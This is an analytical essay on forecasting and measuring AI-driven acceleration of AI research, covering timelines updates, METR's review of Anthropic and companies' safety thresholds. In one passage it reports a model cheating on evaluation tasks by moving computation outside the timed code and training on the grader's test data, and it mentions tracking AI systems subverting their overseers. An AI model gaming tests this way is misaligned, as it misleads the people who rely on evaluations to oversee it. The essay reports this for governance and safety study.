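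Revenue for the whole industry can also mislead because its growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the next.

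The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs without working out the results, found the agreement striking and took it as a reason for somewhat more confidence. A comparison with *AI 2027* also seemed to agree. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo thought a pace of 60% would mean early 2028.

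This is weak confirmation, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods. A forecaster who already expects full coding automation in 2028 will tend to find values for the required horizon, doubling time and revenue threshold plausible if they fit that date, even without calculating the result. The forecasters said they might have been biased this way without noticing, and that Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing values for it.

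All three methods also rely on the same model of computing power, staff and algorithmic progress. Each method estimates the capability at which coding becomes fully automated, and the model then determines when AI gets there. If the model is wrong about how fast chips will arrive, all three dates are wrong in the same direction. The comparison with *AI 2027* depends on how one averages the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%.

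The agreement mainly shows that Kokotajlo's views about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with one another. It would be stronger evidence if different people had set each input without knowing what the others expected, or if the inputs were measurements instead of guesses.

### How the forecasts moved

The forecasts have moved both ways, and not always because of new evidence. The model the group used for *AI 2027* gave a median of 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat stronger. The December 2025 model gave 2032. The forecasters attributed most of this three-to-five-year delay to better modeling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, which led them to expect less of a speedup in that period. This change moved their views more than all the data they had seen since April.

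With Lifland's values, the December model put full coding automation in late 2030. Lifland then pushed this back to mid-2032 to account for possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. Kokotajlo mostly followed the model, despite a strong intuition that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away.

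In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Part of the change came from a shorter measured doubling time for METR's horizon, and part came from a new, lower guess at the required horizon. The mid-2026 update, which introduced the uplift method, moved the dates only slightly. It also specified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or industry slowdown.

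### The November 2026 update

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) made the forecasts much earlier. They now focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

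Their main reason is METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's calculation that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, which gives an AI speedup of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In their August model, even Kokotajlo's values gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

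The estimate rests on one company's benchmark results and on METR's judgment about their cause. Lorica reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other companies' models gives 1.4, in which case AI's contribution would be only about 1.3. Bot Mutiny mentions two explanations that METR offers for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

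METR also had other evidence, but outsiders cannot assess most of it. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the redactions include the reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI.

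Lifland and colleagues use the estimate in several calculations:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
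| Keeping only simulations from the August model with an AI speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. How fast it improves is uncertain, because Jaffe and Sherburn found a much faster recent trend when measuring compute saved than when measuring final scores.

The date of February 2027 needs particular care because it depends on a small set of extreme simulations. The August model runs many simulations with different values, and the filter discards those that don't match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's values, fewer than 4% of the simulations had a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the date later. If the model failed to predict the speedup because its structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may match the present for the wrong reasons and be a poor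 guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modeling might contain mistakes.

### Disagreement about the cause of the acceleration

How much the estimate should change a forecast depends partly on how productive Anthropic's researchers have become. Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress would at first take an uplift of 4 to 9. Sustaining that pace takes more because of diminishing returns, so Cotra suggests that uplift may now be about 10. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported about 12.

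Together with the March poll, that figure would mean the reported gain grew from 3 to 11 in seven months, doubling every 3.7 months. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that staff answered the later polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli finds even an uplift of 7 implausible. Under Greenblatt's formula and an assumption about how much adding staff helps, a company with that uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep using the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of only about 1.3. However, OpenAI asked about falling back to the older model GPT-5.2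 rather than to no AI, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and the uplift compared with no AI must be higher.

Tadepalli also suggests that the acceleration could have come from faster growth in compute for experiments, which METR did not rule out. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, if experimental compute were twice its usual trend, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The uplift needed to explain METR's 1.9 would then fall from about 4.7 to 2.7. AI would still have caused part of the acceleration, but a forecast that attributed all of it to AI would overestimate the next model's effect.

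Others agree with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the expected outcome. Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier because of what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress.

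The step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything depends on further assumptions. Tadepalli notes that METR's assessment provides no evidence about this step, and that many people with later forecasts expect the delay to come here, for example because data from other fields is hard to collect. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) tests a related assumption with a model based on the November update. The model separates the skill of finding experiments whose results hold up at larger scale from the skill of judging whether good results have real value. If both skills improve at the rate that Lifland and colleagues assume for research taste, AI surpasses top experts in June 2027. If judgment of real value improves at a sixth of that rate, because it is harder to measure and train, the date is February 2029, but nobody has measured how fast this judgment improves.

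### Forecasts conditional on a test result

Asking people how a particular test result would change their expectations avoids choosing a growth rate or a threshold. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study of this kind with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects.

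The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the two-year period.

| Assumed result | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
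|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups thought they would learn little about the likelihood of acceleration if AI beat people on RE-Bench, which has day-long tasks. Many participants already expected this to happen by 2027, so seeing it happen should not change their forecasts much. One participant also pointed out that RE-Bench barely tests novelty and open-ended planning.

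The longer projects mattered much more to the superforecasters, whose median more than doubled, from 8% to 18%. If one person held both of those probabilities, they would also limit the chance that person could give the month-long result. The 8% has to be an average of the person's forecasts with and without the result, weighted by how likely each case is. If the person gives the result a 30% chance, then failing to see it should lower their forecast for acceleration to about 4%. They cannot give the result more than a 44% chance, because 44% of 18% already makes up the whole 8%.

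The experts' median hardly moved. An expert whose forecast hardly moved might already have been nearly certain that AI would succeed at month-long projects, or might have thought that success would make little difference to the pace of progress. The medians can't distinguish between these explanations, and they can hide large individual changes in opposite directions. Experts did respond to another hypothetical, judging a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

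Conditional forecasts like these help people choose which tests to build by showing which results would change minds and which disagreements those results would settle. They do not show that success at month-long projects would cause acceleration. A forecaster might raise the estimate only because such a success would mean AI in general was improving faster than expected. The 20.5% and 18% estimates could also both be inaccurate even though they are close, especially since there were only 18 participants and some seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

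Researchers can score the forecasts only if the assumed result occurs and the deadline passes. METR's November estimate doesn't settle whether they are right, because it is for roughly a doubling at one company over one year, and it uses a different scale and a more recent baseline.

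## How AI developers judge whether their research has accelerated

AI developers have to decide whether their research has already sped up, because their safety policies say they should have stronger safeguards in place when it reaches certain thresholds. At Anthropic, thezvi reports, these include ambitious security projects, logging all critical AI development so that AI can check it for problems, and systematically assessing how its models behave. These measures take time and money, and the company itself decides whether it needs them yet.

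### What the thresholds require

Under the policy Anthropic described in April 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic's example of a dramatic acceleration is a doubling, which fits two years of progress into one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, not acceleration from hiring, better tools or more chips. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to trigger early in that loop.

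Anthropic had updated the threshold by August. In that month's risk report, as quoted by thezvi, it kept the doubling, measured against "pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic regards a doubling as a possible early warning of a far more extreme danger, in which AI progress within one year is equivalent to scaling up by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion.

OpenAI set two thresholds in the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI sustain, for several months, a pace at which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

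Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy also sets separate thresholds for replacement and acceleration. The first covers AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The second covers AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The February 2025 version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

| Threshold | What the company has to measure | Baseline |
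|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replacement | Whether AI can do every research job, and at what cost | Its present research staff |
| Anthropic: doubling | The pace of progress, and how much of the change AI caused | The pace before AI accelerated research |
| OpenAI: High | The value of AI to researchers, expressed as extra staff | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI: Critical (speed) | The time between equally large improvements | 2024 |
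| Google DeepMind: replacement | Whether AI can do a whole team's work, and at what cost | Its present teams |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | The pace of progress, and AI's part in it | Historical rates |

OpenAI's High threshold is much easier to reach than Anthropic's doubling. It resembles parallel labor acceleration because it compares AI with additional staff. Suppose an assistant for every researcher raised the value of their work by half, as doubling the staff did for the hypothetical team of ten. The AI progress speedup would then be only about 1.2 under Greenblatt's formula. The Critical threshold requires a speedup of 5, which corresponds to an uplift of about 34 in the same formula, slightly outside the range in which Greenblatt trusts it.

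Whether a developer finds that its research has accelerated can depend on the baseline period it chooses. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Coding agents were still weak then, so a company that used a baseline from before 2024 could have seen its pace of progress almost double with little help from AI. METR compares Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's earlier progress followed Epoch AI's index, a pace 1.9 times as fast as in that period would be about 3.6 times as fast as before it.

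### Testing whether the trend has steepened

In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, but its older task tests could no longer support that conclusion. The model passed the marks for eight hours of human work on every task that had them, and the 40-hour marks on two thirds. It also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen on these tests before. In one task, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded those runs.

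Anthropic therefore added a test of whether its models were improving faster than before, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the pattern of scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on a single scale, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The April version used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

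Anthropic then plots its own models by date and keeps only those that set a new high. It picks one of them as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A result of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it. For Mythos Preview, the result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models served as the breakpoint.

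A single good model can produce a range like that. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and each scores 4 points higher than the last, until one scores 12 points higher. The five scores are 100, 104, 108, 112 and 124. A line fitted from the fourth model onward is 3 times as steep as the old trend, but a line from the third is 2 times as steep, and a line from the second is 1.6 times as steep. If the next two models gain only 4 points each, the line from the fourth model also becomes 1.6 times as steep as the old trend. As Anthropic said, nobody could know in April whether Mythos Preview was a jump of this kind or the start of a faster trend.

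The score for Mythos Preview was also imprecise, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It repeated the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks and models. It also repeated the analysis as of each past release date, to check whether every new model had looked like an acceleration when it was released.

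### What caused the change

Most of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 lies above 2, so the test could not rule out a doubling. Anthropic's conclusion depended on its reasons for thinking AI had not caused a doubling.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances that had improved Mythos Preview, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research was sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more detail.

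Interviews like these can miss indirect help. If AI spends a month fixing a researcher's code, the researcher may find a new training method a month earlier, even though AI contributed nothing to the idea. The interviews also covered only the gains that Anthropic could identify, and METR's first trial showed that people can misjudge how AI affects even their own work.

Anthropic also relied on its estimate that a fourfold productivity gain leads to much less than a doubling of progress, and on its finding that early reports of major contributions by the model were exaggerated.

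Anthropic's remaining argument was that any AI-driven acceleration in the trend up to Mythos Preview must have come from the older models that helped build it, not from Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic's staff got wide access to an early version on February 24, and the company published its assessment on April 7. Six weeks was too short for the model's own contribution to show up in a successor.

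Greenblatt objected in a footnote to the Redwood Research essay that this reasoning is backward. If weaker models had already accelerated research a lot, a stronger model should accelerate it more. If Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had sped up progress by a factor of 1.8 while Anthropic was building Mythos Preview, that would be good evidence that Mythos Preview could push the factor above 2, before anyone had observed it. Greenblatt called this a minor or moderate problem, and it does not affect the evidence from the interviews. If the older models contributed almost nothing, there is no earlier acceleration to extend. But if the threshold is meant as an early warning, developers can't wait until the next model is built to learn that the present one was important.

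Outside testers also gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. It rediscovered four of them, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find, test and implement the four. They also found that the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem was well defined and gave quick feedback, which favors AI, but the model had too little time to run many experiments. The result shows that the model had become better at research, but not how much faster Anthropic was working, because that depends on how many such problems its staff had and what they did with the time saved.

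### How a trend line can mislead

Anthropic says that if the pace of progress has not increased, one can be reasonably sure that AI has not accelerated it. This doesn't follow if progress is getting harder. The observed pace is the pace the company would have had without AI multiplied by AI's effect, and either can change independently. The numbers below are invented, with the old pace set to 1.

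| Situation | Pace without AI | Factor from AI | Pace in the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress gets harder and AI makes up for it | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| A new training method works well and AI plays no part | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| New staff and AI both help | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2 |
| AI has just become more useful, but the newest models were built before that | 1 | 2 now, 1.2 earlier | 1.2 |

In the top row, the line is straight even though AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with what the company could now do without it. The company has reached Anthropic's threshold if that is the right comparison, but not if progress should be compared with the pace before AI, which was the same as it is now. The straight line would reassure someone who fears that society will have too little time to adapt, but not someone looking for the start of a feedback loop, because the next model may raise AI's factor from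 2 to 4.

Slower growth in training compute can hide a real acceleration in the same way, and faster growth can look like an acceleration in research when there is none. METR ruled out faster compute growth as the explanation for Anthropic's recent pace, but hiring is harder to rule out. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

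Scores lag behind research, which makes the trend in scores look slower than the research itself. A better method must go through experiments and a training run before it raises any score, and outsiders then have to wait for a release. Anthropic's "Model 2", which it described in August, was more capable than its best public model, but the company had no plans to release it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change in pace before or after. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included. METR dated these models by the day most of Anthropic's staff could use them, which removes the wait for a release but not the time spent building them.

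New training methods are the best-documented cause of a false signal. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three. The best fit gave reasoning models their own trend, which began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. Within the same few months, companies began to use more compute for each answer, more reinforcement learning, and written-out reasoning, so Epoch AI could not say which mattered most. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning problems in WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

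Tests that have become too easy can also distort the trend. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this problem with METR's time horizon in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so METR could tell that it was better than earlier models but not by how much. The apparent acceleration of the preceding months might have been real or a statistical artifact.

Estimates also depend on modeling choices. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Defensible analyses could therefore place a company below its threshold or far above it, and the company or its critics could pick whichever suited them.

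### "Less than 2" or "roughly 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. It was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

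The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

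The two wordings give similar estimates, but one puts the company below its threshold and the other leaves open whether it is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high.

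On September 1, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged the risk from automated research to be low, because the model was well below its human researchers and engineers and because its ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends". The second reason is weak evidence against a doubling, because comparing a model with its recent predecessors does not measure how far the pace of research has moved from the baseline. If each model speeds up research more than the last, a model that follows the trend exactly will eventually take the company past the threshold.

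Later estimates were higher than many outsiders had expected. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, about six weeks before the debate over METR's November assessment. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

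METR's finding that the pace had roughly doubled is not enough to show that Anthropic has reached the threshold, because only AI's contribution counts. METR tentatively judged that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the total pace must reach 2.25 times the old one for AI's contribution to equal a doubling, since 80% of the extra 1.25 is 1. Another method compares the actual pace with the pace the company would have had without AI. By that method, the total must be about 2.7 times the old pace, because the other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is below both figures, but its confidence interval includes both. Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not have been surprised by a total as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The evidence therefore does not settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, but it no longer supports a confident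 "no".

Anthropic did not dispute most of this. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to Brinsa. The argument resumed days later with the release of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for its discussion of the system card's treatment of automated research.

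### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied on task tests, as Anthropic used to. In August 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 had not reached the High threshold. The tests included replicating research papers, reproducing code changes made by OpenAI engineers, and diagnosing 20 internal problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used RE-Bench and concluded that the model had not reached the company's thresholds for AI research.

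Much stronger models have since overtaken the ones both companies judged, so the method is of more interest than the answers. Neither company needed to convert scores into research speed, because a model that fails most of the problems a mid-career engineer would solve can't be as useful as that engineer. This argument works only while scores are low. Once a model passes the tests, a company has to show how much time the model saves, what that time is worth and how far compute limits the gain.

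Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. RE-Bench and the paper-replication test are public, so other researchers can run them on any model they can access. OpenAI's internal problems, which resemble those in Anthropic's CoBench, are closer to real research than a public benchmark is, but outsiders can't judge how hard the problems are or whether the grading is fair.

### The case for relying on expert judgment

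Anthropic has a reasonable case for relying on its staff's judgment. Its models now do well on formal tests, and their remaining weaknesses show up over weeks of ordinary work. Staff can also investigate a surprising success and find that a person supplied the idea, which they could not learn from a score. A mechanical rule could be less reliable, because if Anthropic had applied the slope ratio in April without asking about causes, two new training methods in a row could have triggered a warning about AI-driven acceleration even if AI had contributed to neither.

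Anthropic also has a reason to keep some of its evidence secret. METR reports that Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic published which methods produced the recent gains, competitors could use them to move faster, which would add to the danger that the thresholds exist to limit.

This justifies hiding methods, but not everything that Anthropic has left out. A competitor gains little from knowing the wording of a survey question, the number of people who answered it or the range of estimates among senior staff. In August, the private version included a remark that the factor might already exceed 2. The remark reveals no method, but the public version omitted it, and readers learned of it only because METR had access to the private one.

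Expert judgment also has to be reliable enough to support the conclusions drawn from it. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of how Anthropic had surveyed its staff. The people who judge the model also work for the company that would bear the burden if the model reached the threshold. By October, they disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

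Confidential outside review can correct some of these problems. In its review of Anthropic, METR drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and about fifteen interviews, but did not test the unreleased models itself. It took no payment and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests and decide what METR published, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". The review also depended on Anthropic's consent. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of a risk report but did not do so in August. He supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence, which would not require the company's consent.

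### Fourteen metrics for automated research

In 2026, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the University of Oxford proposed that companies track 14 metrics of how far they have automated AI research and what effects this has. They reasoned that capability benchmarks, the main source of data so far, may not reflect how companies use AI. The metrics include how researchers divide their time, what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labor, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them.

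Data on how researchers spend their time would help convert coding uplift into researcher uplift, because Kwa's estimate depends on the share of their work that coding used to take up and the share it takes up now. If Anthropic reported that coding's share had fallen from 50% to about a third while code output rose eightfold, Kwa's model would imply an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 and a coding uplift of about 12. Records from before coding agents would be especially useful, but companies can no longer collect them.

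The capital share helps convert researcher uplift into research speedup. Cunningham and colleagues show that the labor exponent equals labor's share of research spending if a company divides its money well. An uplift of 4 then makes research about 1.7 times as fast if labor's share is 40%, but only about 1.3 times as fast if it is 20%. However, chips can run either experiments or AI agents that do a researcher's work, so a rising capital share could mean that experiments have become a tighter bottleneck or that AI is replacing people. Distinguishing these explanations would require companies to report the two uses of compute separately.

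Subversion incidents measure whether people can still control research that AI increasingly carries out. That matters for safety even if progress has not sped up, so a threshold based on speed alone would not detect a loss of control.

Time records and spending shares don't show what would have happened without AI, which is the hardest part of Anthropic's threshold to establish. Experiments that give some teams less AI or less compute could help, but they would slow down the teams involved. The GovAI and Oxford researchers want both companies and outside organizations to track the metrics, with government support. Common definitions would be useful even for simple figures, because the questions and respondents in Anthropic's staff surveys changed from one model to the next.
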